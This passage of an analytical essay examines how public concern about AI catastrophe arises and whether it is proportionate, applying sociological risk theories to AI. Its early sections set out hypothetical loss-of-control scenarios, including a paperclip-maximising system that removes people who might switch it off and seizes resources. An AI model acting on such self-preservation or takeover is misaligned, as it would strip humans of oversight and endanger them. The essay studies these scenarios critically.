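# How public concern about AI catastrophe forms, and whether it is proportionate

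## The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how it reached the public

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale. Its most extreme form is existential risk, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines as the potential for human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's ability to thrive. For a long time, mainly novelists, philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed the idea. Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public about it, politicians have campaigned on it and legislators have written laws with it in mind. No harm of this kind has happened, so people who worry about it and people who dismiss it are both judging a forecast.

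### The feared outcomes

The warnings cover several scenarios. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause destruction. A group might design a pathogen it could not have designed without AI, or an army might automate a war. In loss of control, a capable system pursues an aim its makers did not intend, and they can no longer stop it. In gradual disempowerment, people and institutions lose control without any attack or takeover, by handing one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper or faster, until they cannot take the decisions back. Some scenarios mix these. Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, quotes a computer science professor who thinks AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems".

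According to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* ("95 scenarios of catastrophe through AI"), a news report of November 2026, researchers on a project called AIxrisks screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 that set out at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia. They counted 95 paths. The list also includes a totalitarian regime that uses AI to keep itself in power. Adding a scenario to the literature takes very little effort, and the researchers warn that the number of paths of a given type does not show how likely that type is.

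Some experts think people could lose control of AI. The best-known argument for this uses two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Kasirzadeh sets out. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a highly capable system won't necessarily have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly anything. Bostrom's illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it has a reason to remove the people who might switch it off and to use their bodies as raw material. In a similar example, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attribute to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine takes over the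 Earth's resources to build supercomputers that will help it prove a mathematical conjecture.

Both theses concern what could happen. Neither includes an estimate of how often training would produce a system with such goals, or of the chance that engineers would notice in time. A more practical worry comes from how engineers make current systems. A large AI model is a neural network with hundreds of billions of numerical parameters or more, and training sets their values. Researchers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do, so a developer cannot check it for bad aims the way a programmer checks a line of code.

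Sceptics find the academic case weak. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also criticised a considerable share of the papers for tying loss of control to machine consciousness or sentience. That criticism does not apply to the paperclip argument, which requires only a machine that plans well. But the argument still lacks support as long as nobody can say how likely such a machine is.

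### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could come about. Under the decisive hypothesis, it is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission looks minor.

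In the decisive case, a single source of disruption reaches every important system, and each gain in computing power makes the next one easier, with nothing to limit the growth. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each disrupt one part of society. As these disruptions worsen one another, society becomes less able to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which no single AI system is powerful enough to threaten humanity. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and text have become so common that people cannot agree on what is true. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators. Then a cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents, and financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People who trust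 no source of information cannot organise a response, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without destroying humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread. It is weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, which is what makes a catastrophe existential, because most economies recovered within a few years. Like the accumulative path, gradual disempowerment would happen slowly, but it could end without a crash, with the world running smoothly and people no longer in control of it.

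If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the usual division of AI worries into "ethical" and "existential" is mistaken, because today's harms are the early stages of the later disaster. Many people in the debate treat the two as separate. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who left Google to speak about existential risk, said in a 2023 interview that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI.

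### Present harms, warning incidents and forecasts

Public debate runs together three things that call for different evidence.

Some harms from AI are already occurring. Kasirzadeh's list includes discrimination by biased systems, leaks of personal data, mass surveillance and the spread of false content. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) adds deepfake pornography. Investigators can look for the victims of these harms, count them and ask what a remedy would cost.

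A warning incident, which risk researchers call a signal event, is one that people take as a sign of larger danger to come, regardless of how much damage it did. In one example, researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether machine learning could help create toxic agents resembling the nerve agent VX. Nobody was harmed, but Kasirzadeh treats the work as a wake-up call because it suggests that software can lower the technical barriers to making such weapons. An investigator has to establish what happened and then judge how strongly it supports a conclusion about the future. Designing a toxic molecule on a computer is still some way from making a weapon, and the incident alone cannot show how far.

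A catastrophe that has only been forecast has no victims to count, so the evidence for it consists of arguments, analogies with other dangers, trends in what AI systems can do, and the judgment of people who study them. Hoes and Gilardi call the existential risks "largely speculative" and the immediate harms current, and add that the two accounts do not necessarily exclude each other.

Campaigners have often listed different kinds of harm together. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asks in quick succession whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". A reader who is rightly confident about the first harm, having seen propaganda made with AI, may become just as confident about the last. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction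 Statement Press Release* (2023) is more careful and separates effects "already being felt" from the risks of more advanced systems. But even there, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, includes "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, a word that other writers reserve for humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

Merging the categories can also favour the sceptic, because showing that a particular incident was trivial can then seem to refute the forecast. Whether one incident was trivial or serious does not settle whether the forecast is right.

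### A timeline, 2014 to 2026

The fear of an AI catastrophe is much older than the technology. Kasirzadeh traces it from the novelist Samuel Butler (1863) through the mathematicians Alan Turing (1950), Norbert Wiener (1960) and Irving J. Good (1966). The dates below show when it spread into wider public discussion.

- July 2014: Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people would be hard to control and could take over the world to achieve its goals.
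- 24 October 2014: Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.
- 2 December 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.
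- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published its letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 1–2 November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
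- 16 September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* best-seller list.
- September 2026: A departing employee of the AI company Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and a safety researcher there put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.
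- 7 November 2026: Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Over these twelve years, warnings also began to describe a nearer danger. In 2014, even Rollo Carpenter, the software developer who dissented in the BBC's report, expected full artificial intelligence to take a few decades, and Hawking was speaking of machines that nobody had yet built. In September 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People still disagreed about whether such scenarios were plausible, and Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday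 Scenarios* (2026) noted that this debate had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing development.

### From a claim to a public concern

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the public's concern about one can only come from what other people tell them. Sociologists use the term claims-making for trying to persuade others that a condition is a problem and that something must be done about it. Opponents make counter-claims that the problem is unreal, exaggerated or less urgent than another, or that the people raising it are serving their own interests. Both sides have evidence to offer and interests of their own.

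People and institutions that pass on news of a hazard can raise public concern about it, which is called social amplification of risk, or lower it, which is called attenuation. The BBC's 2014 report did a little of both. Hawking made his remark in answer to a question about an upgrade to his speech equipment, and the editors amplified it by putting the end of mankind in the headline. Further down, they attenuated it by quoting Carpenter, who believed that "we will remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". Amplification is not always exaggeration, because if people underrate a danger, more prominent coverage may bring their concern closer to the right level.

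Concern about a harm, or a response to it, is proportionate if it fits the harm's size and probability. For familiar risks, the standard calculation multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. In an example from Kasirzadeh, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice from an AI model, with an average liability claim of $500,000, gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. An insurer can estimate both numbers from past cases, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. People who disagree about its probability by a factor of a thousand will disagree by the same factor about how much concern is reasonable. Waiting won't quickly settle the disagreement either, because even if the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10%, the most likely outcome is ten years without one.

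### Why origin does not settle truth

Even an accurate account of how a concern arose does not show whether the danger is real. Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Bareis and colleagues describe critics who see talk of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre by people committed to human enhancement, faster technological progress or longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Even if those critics are right about the motives, whether engineers could stop a highly capable system with the wrong goals would still depend on the system and the engineers.

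Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement while running companies that were building AI. Some readers will see their signatures as advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Others will see an unusually candid admission, but both readings are guesses about the signers' motives.

Where a claim comes from does matter when the speaker's word is the evidence. Most people cannot check a technical argument about AI and have to rely on someone who can, so it is reasonable for them to ask what that person knows and stands to gain, and how many independent judgments lie behind an apparent consensus. A hundred experts who all took their view from the same book are weaker evidence than ten who reached it separately. The same is true of experts who call the danger imaginary.

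## Theories of how a danger becomes a public issue

The number of people a danger harms is a poor guide to how much the public worries about it. Since the 1970s, sociologists, psychologists and legal scholars have offered several explanations for the mismatch, which differ on who raises an alarm, what sets it off and how soon it fades. The theorists worked from cases such as child abduction, pollution and nuclear accidents, so applying their ideas to AI is an extrapolation. It is still useful, because each theory implies something about AI that evidence could disprove.

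### Problems as claims

Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse (1977), in *Constructing Social Problems*, proposed that sociologists study complaints about harmful conditions, rather than conditions such as poverty or crime themselves, as they had before. They defined a social problem as what people do when they assert that some condition is unjust, immoral or harmful and that someone ought to deal with it. They called the condition "putative" because people allege it and the sociologist takes no position on whether they are right. A complaint about something imaginary can therefore be a social problem, but a condition that hurts thousands of people is not one if nobody complains. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse's 'Radical' Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, argues that this idea is still radical compared with most of what sociologists write about social problems.

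*Social Problems* (1973), an earlier article by the same two authors, describes four stages that a problem typically goes through. First, a group asserts that a condition exists, calls it harmful and tries to make it a political issue. An official body then recognises the complaint, perhaps by opening an inquiry or founding an agency. Later, the complaints return, now about how officials are handling the matter. Finally, some complainants give up on the official channels and build their own institutions. The model therefore predicts that official recognition will not satisfy the people who demanded it, and it would be wrong about AI if campaigners stopped campaigning once governments had founded AI safety bodies.

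In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos applies a related approach to AI and says that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios despite knowing little or nothing about AI programming. Such an account can help explain why people listened between 2014 and 2018. On a strict reading of Spector and Kitsuse, it should leave aside whether the scenarios were plausible.

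That neutrality is hard to maintain. In 1985 the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch pointed out that studies of this kind usually rest on an unstated assumption about the condition itself. A typical study would show that officials had redefined a drug although the drug had stayed the same, and conclude that something social must explain the new definition. That conclusion holds only if the sociologist knows that the drug stayed the same. Nobody could assume this about AI, because the systems changed enormously between 2014 and 2026, and some of the growth in concern may come from people noticing those changes.

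### The parts of a claim

Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*, describes the alleged condition as justifying a response. A claim is therefore an argument for action. In 1987 the sociologist Joel Best analyzed such arguments using categories from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Grounds are statements about the problem that the audience should accept as fact. Warrants are the values or principles that justify moving from those facts to a demand. Conclusions state what people should do.

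Best studied the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s. The campaign's grounds included a broad definition, horrific examples and large estimates. Activists spoke of 2 million missing children a year, a figure that included runaways and children taken by a parent in a custody dispute, while estimates of abductions by strangers ranged from 4,000 to 50,000. The examples people remembered were of murdered children. Polls found that most people thought strangers were behind most cases, as one would expect if the public had combined the worst examples with the largest estimate. The warrants were the innocence of children and the evil of those who preyed on them, which few people were willing to dispute.

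*Making Social Problems*, a university textbook, describes grounds as statements that warn about a problem's severity or scope by telling people whom it affects and how. Best divides grounds into domain statements, which say what belongs to the problem; orientation statements, which say what kind of problem it is, such as medical or legal; examples; and estimates of how many people the problem affects, how fast it is growing and who is at risk. *Best Rhetoric in Claimsmaking*, a set of course notes, lists warrants that include blameless victims, association with other evils, deficient policies and threats to rights and freedoms.

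In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a short statement calling on the world to prioritise "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". It grouped this danger with nuclear war and pandemics as "societal-scale" risks.

The grounds are the six words "the risk of extinction from AI". They define the domain narrowly, leaving out biased software, lost jobs and surveillance. The phrase "societal-scale" presents the danger as something for governments to manage rather than a defect in a product. The statement gives no example and no estimate of how likely extinction is or how fast the risk is growing, though the word "extinction" implies that everyone is at risk. The only reason given to believe in the danger is the list of signatures underneath, so the statement relies on the signatories' standing where a longer text would use evidence.

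The main warrant is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Most people already accept that governments should try to prevent both, and if AI belongs in the same class, consistency requires the same effort. In Best's terms, this is close to association with other evils. But the comparison concerns how much damage AI could do, not how likely that damage is. Pandemics have killed people throughout history, and American aircraft destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons, but AI has caused no comparable disaster. A second, unstated warrant is that extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention.

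The extinction statement concludes that mitigation "should be a global priority", without specifying who should act or what they should do. People who disagree about almost every policy can therefore sign it, whereas anyone who thought a pause unworkable had a reason not to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for one. But the lack of detail also allows nearly any government to claim that it is complying with the statement.

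Best's categories also apply to the counter-claims. Someone who says there is no evidence that AI could cause extinction is attacking the grounds, while someone who says AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon is attacking the warrant. A critic who accepts both but wants governments to deal with present harms first is disputing the conclusion. When people in this debate talk past one another, it is often because they answer an attack on one part of the argument by defending another.

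Best's scheme predicts little. It implies at most that a claim with a vivid example and a large number should do better than a claim with neither. The extinction statement had neither and still made news around the world, so famous speakers can apparently make up for the lack of both, at least for a while.

### Competition for attention

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, by Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988), treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete. They compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts, campaign groups and charitable foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A front page has room for only a handful of stories, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings. Individuals have limits too, since most people can worry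 about only a few distant matters on top of their own affairs.

Far more problems exist than the arenas can hold, so only some get into each one. Drama and novelty help a problem get in, as does fitting widely shared beliefs or what powerful groups want. Repetition hurts its chances, because audiences stop reacting to a warning they have heard many times. Hudson's *Celebrity status* summarizes the model as a hierarchy in which a few problems achieve celebrity status, a larger number hold some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

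Attention to a problem in one arena also draws attention to it in others. A newspaper story prompts a hearing, and reporters then cover the testimony. This feedback can quickly make a problem more prominent, until the arenas run out of capacity or the audience gets bored. Promoters have to find new drama to keep the problem in public view, so Hilgartner and Bosk expect it to be redefined in successive waves.

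This implies that warnings about AI will keep getting sharper or nearer in time, even if the danger does not change. Warnings have shifted towards nearer dangers since 2014, as this would predict, but the technology also advanced, and that alone could explain the shift. It also implies that catastrophic risk will crowd out rival concerns, including concern about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this and did not find that catastrophic risk distracted people from present harms.

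The model dates from a time when a small number of editors controlled most of the space. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* examined whether blogs had changed this. It concluded that blogs add capacity and give outsiders a better chance of speaking, but that only a few became recognised arenas and bloggers still competed for mainstream media coverage. So the internet seems to have made it easier to make claims without doing much to help those claims reach an audience.

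Competition between broad problems also only loosely explains why one event or book catches on and another doesn't. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about pesticides, received substantial coverage in an American chemical trade journal, while *The Limits to Growth*, another famous environmental book, received little.

### Alarm and boredom

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) argued that what Americans regard as a crisis depends less on changes in real conditions than on a regular five-stage cycle of rising interest and growing boredom.

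1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people take notice.
2. A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. The alarm comes with great confidence that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Drivers dislike smog but go on buying cars.
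4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, others push the subject out of their minds because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its alarming stage.
5. The issue survives in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals. The programmes and agencies created at the height of interest usually remain.

Downs predicts that attention falls while the problem is still largely unsolved, then settles above its original level because the new institutions keep working on the issue. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) point out that his cycle describes how much people think about a problem, which can change while their opinions stay the same. A person may believe that humans are causing global warming and that it is harmful, yet hardly ever think about it. This distinction matters when interpreting opinion polls.

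Downs based the cycle on his own observation of American politics, without measuring attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in US federal government records. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had at least one clear peak. Changes were most concentrated in environmental policy, where 67% came in the 1970s and early 1980s, while natural resources had only 29% in its busiest decade. These peaks coincided with the peak of public concern or came just after it.

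As Downs expected, activity did not fall back to its earlier level. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood could make the comparison, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. In commerce, for example, replacements made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. This is decent evidence that public attention creates institutions that outlast it, but weaker evidence that the public gets bored. A reorganised agency is only an indirect sign of what the public is thinking about, and a federal government that was growing anyway would also show more activity in later decades.

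Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and lack any lasting excitement of their own. Catastrophic AI risk fits this description only partly. Powerful companies do benefit from building AI, but extinction would affect everyone, and the idea of it is dramatic. The largest difference is that Downs was writing about existing conditions, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast.

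### The social amplification framework

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes provoke strong public reactions. It borrows the idea of amplification from communications engineering, where a transmitter receives a signal, strengthens or weakens parts of it and sends it on. One of its main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, which shows the steps of amplification in order.

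1. A hazard gives rise to an event, which may be an accident, the discovery of pollution or merely a report of exposure. At Three Mile Island the reactor released radioactivity that, in the authors' judgment, was unlikely to kill anyone.
2. Signals carry news of the event. Besides facts, a message contains inferences, value judgments and symbols. One report warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days, and nuclear energy already brought mushroom clouds to mind.
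3. Amplification stations receive the signals. These include scientists, regulators, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station filters out most of what reaches it, interprets the rest, attaches values to it and passes on a new message. Anyone who receives the message becomes another station.
4. The public responds. People rely on mental shortcuts, follow the groups they belong to, ask what the event says about the future and may come to shun a place or a technology altogether.
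5. The response has secondary effects. After Three Mile Island these included stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and huge losses for the plant's owner. People treat the effects as fresh news, and the process starts again further out, like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

The effects of public reaction can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French cheesemakers at first welcomed their rival's trouble, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A response can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

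Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that tend to increase concern: its volume, dispute over it, dramatic presentation, and the associations of the words used. Dispute is the least obvious of the four. When experts argue in public, people begin to doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and those who already fear it are likely to fear it more. A scientist who dismisses an AI warning on television could therefore add to the alarm.

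Scientists are stations too, and may be the first to filter information about a danger. In 1984, amid public worry about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. From the beginning, the press and the public heard about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air.

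The same stations that amplify public concern can also reduce it, which is called attenuation. "The Social Amplification of Risk" gives the examples of indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and cancer-causing moulds in peanut butter, all well-documented dangers that aroused little interest. The paper adds that some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could cope with the full list of risks they face in a day.

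How strongly people respond to an event depends partly on what it seems to foretell, which is called its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can suggest that no one is in control and that worse will follow. The paper's list of events with high signal value includes the resignation of a regulator or company official on grounds of conscience, from which people infer that managers are hiding the risk. A departing employee of an AI company who warns of extinction, as one at Anthropic did in September 2026, fits that description closely.

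Some experimental evidence supports parts of the framework. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which perceived risk grew as people passed information on a controversial topic along a chain. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, gave 491 participants accounts of AI health advice that stressed either its benefits or its risks. The accounts that stressed risk raised perceived risk, but on average they changed neither attitudes towards using the AI nor the intention to use it. The participants only read about an AI system, and the study did not address catastrophe.

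Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and left open whether it could ever predict which risks would be amplified. James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* raises the more basic difficulty that it has never been clear whether the coverage or the risk itself is being amplified. Kasperson and colleagues expressly deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. But their opening puzzle, that the public reacts strongly to risks that experts rate as minor, needs the experts' rating as a baseline. Experts disagree about the risk from AI, so even that baseline is missing.

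### Dread and unknown risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who helped develop the framework, had already studied which hazards people fear. *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarises this work, in which volunteers rated dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that identifies which ratings rise and fall together, showed that two dimensions accounted for most of the variation.

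Slovic described two factors in how people perceive risk. The first, dread risk, combines dread with lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Bicycles scored low on both factors, and nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Handguns scored high mainly on dread risk, and microwave ovens mainly on unknown risk.

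Dread mattered most to the public. The more people dreaded a hazard, the higher they rated its risk and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did. Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply mistaken, because people may reasonably care about things a yearly death count leaves out, such as consent, fairness and the possibility of a disaster that kills everyone at once.

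The two dimensions, dread and poor understanding, also help to explain signal events. People infer more about the future from an accident involving a dreaded and poorly understood technology than from a larger accident involving a familiar one.

An AI catastrophe as campaigners describe it would sit near the top of both scales, while a chatbot that helps with homework would not. This suggests that frequent users should worry less as the technology becomes familiar. If they were just as worried as people who had never tried it, familiarity could not be what determines the concern. Slovic compared average ratings of different hazards, so his results are better evidence of which hazards people fear than of how fear differs from person to person.

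### Availability cascades

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this habit and social pressure to explain how fears spread in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In what they call an availability cascade, someone expresses a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads to more repetition.

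One of the two mechanisms that drive the process is the informational cascade, in which people who know little take other people's statements as evidence. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and each person has a private hint that is right two times out of three. The first two people both receive hints of danger and say so. The third receives a hint of safety, but the three hints together still make the odds two to one that the danger is real, so the third person also reports danger. The fourth person knows that the third would have reported danger whatever their hint was, and so learns nothing from that report. The same is true for everyone after that, so a thousand people may end up agreeing based on two hints. If the danger is not real, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people both receive wrong hints.

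In a reputational cascade, people say what will keep them in good standing. Someone who doubts that a fear is justified stays silent to avoid looking callous, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who understand these dynamics and try to start or direct a cascade. Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Alarm about it helped produce a costly federal clean-up law, although in their reading later studies did not find firm evidence that the chemicals had harmed residents' health.

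A cascade rests on little independent information, so a credible new fact or a few prominent dissenters could reverse it quickly. If people express fear largely to protect their reputations, they should also express less of it in anonymous surveys than in public. Concern that stayed steady despite contrary news, and was as strong in private as in public, would be evidence against a cascade.

The same mechanism can spread unconcern as well as alarm. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet among colleagues who find the subject ridiculous, and the colleagues may take that silence for agreement. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to better insulate officials from sudden public demands so that experts could compare risks. That would help only if the experts had formed their views independently.

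### The five marks of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of how the British press, police and courts reacted to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda defined moral panic by five criteria.

Concern means that people worry more than before about a group's behaviour, which shows up in polls, press coverage and proposed laws. Hostility means that they come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society, or, in Cohen's phrase, as folk devils. Consensus means fairly wide agreement, though not necessarily across the whole country, that the threat is real and serious. Disproportion means that the worry exceeds what the actual harm justifies. Volatility means that panics flare up suddenly and usually subside just as fast, though some leave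 laws or organisations behind.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda compared three accounts of where panics come from. In the first, panics begin among ordinary people. In the second, a powerful elite engineers them to distract the public from something else. In the third, interest groups such as the police, campaigners or the press promote them for their own reasons. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that interest groups usually decide when a panic breaks out and what it is about, but that they need real public anxiety to do so.

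The criteria for a moral panic require hostility toward a folk devil, a group blamed for the threat. Fear of an earthquake does not qualify, however exaggerated, because it has no folk devil. Concern about AI would qualify only if it had a human target, and the companies that build AI are the obvious candidate.

### Who can say that a concern is disproportionate?

Four of the five marks describe behaviour that researchers can observe. The fifth, disproportion, compares that behaviour with the danger, so judging it seems to require knowing how large the danger is. In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected that a famous study of the British alarm over mugging had no standard for a proportionate reaction. Without one, he argued, calling the alarm a panic just expressed dislike of it. Critics have added that scholars tend to find panics in fears they do not share.

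Goode and Ben-Yehuda replied that one can often recognise disproportion without an exact measure of the danger. Signs include invented or grossly exaggerated figures, far more attention to one condition than to another that does as much harm, and a steep rise in attention while the condition itself stays the same. In a new introduction to his book in 2002, Cohen also held that simple research is usually enough to check the factual claims in a panic. The missing-children campaign supports this view, since nobody had to know the exact number of kidnappings to see that estimates ranging from 4,000 to 50,000 had little evidence behind them.

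These replies work well for harms that leave records, but much less well for forecasts. An invented statistic about an AI incident is as easy to expose as any other. But to say that AI gets more attention than an equally harmful condition, we need an estimate of AI's future harm, and people disagree about that estimate. A rise in attention also proves little when the technology is changing at the same time, which is the problem Woolgar and Pawluch identified. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the moral panic concept fits nuclear and environmental risks poorly for much the same reason.

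One option is to follow Kasperson and colleagues and give up the idea of a true risk. Researchers can then describe how concern grew without judging it, but they can no longer say that the public is overreacting or not worried enough, which is what most people who ask about proportion want to know. A more modest option is to work with a range. If defensible estimates of a risk run from one in a million to one in ten, nobody can name the correct level of concern, but a response that would make no sense at any probability in that range is disproportionate.

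### What the theories predict for AI

The table below applies each theory to catastrophic AI risk. The predictions are inferences, since the theorists were writing about other dangers. Several theories predict that experts or activists will speak first and a dramatic event will then spread the alarm, so evidence about how the concern started will be of little help in telling these theories apart. They differ more in how long they predict the concern will last.

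| Theory | Who should speak | What should trigger concern | How long it should last | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims-making | Organised groups with a grievance, later joined by critics of the official response | Persuasive claims, whether or not conditions change | Beyond official recognition, as complaints turn to how officials respond | Campaigners stop once governments act |
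| Public arenas | Competing promoters, along with the reporters and officials who deal with them | New drama when rival problems leave room | As long as promoters can supply fresh drama | Attention stays high through years of repetitive warnings |
| Issue-attention cycle | Experts first, then politicians promising solutions | A dramatic series of events | A short peak, then a decline to a level above the starting point | Attention stays at its peak after the costs become clear, or falls back to where it began |
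| Social amplification | Scientists, regulators, media, campaigners and friends, each reworking the message | An event that suggests nobody is in control, even if it did little damage | As long as secondary effects keep producing new signals | Heavy, dramatic coverage leaves the public no more concerned |
| Dread and unknown risk | No particular speaker | Descriptions of AI as uncontrollable, deadly and new | Until the technology becomes familiar and seems controllable | Familiarity and a sense of control make no difference to concern |
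| Availability cascade | A few early voices, then many people repeating them | A vivid, easily remembered case | Until credible contrary information or open dissent breaks it | Concern survives contrary news and is equally strong in private |
| Moral panic | Interest groups, press and officials, drawing on existing public anxiety | Behaviour that people can blame on a hostile group | Briefly, although laws or organisations may remain | No folk devil, or concern that builds slowly and lasts |

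## Earlier catastrophes predicted before any harm was seen

Unlike the campaigners in Joel Best's study, who could cite murdered children, people who warn of an AI catastrophe have no victims to cite. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, biologists, astronomers, programmers and climate scientists also demanded action against disasters that had not happened, and enough time has passed to compare their fears with what followed.

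### Recombinant DNA

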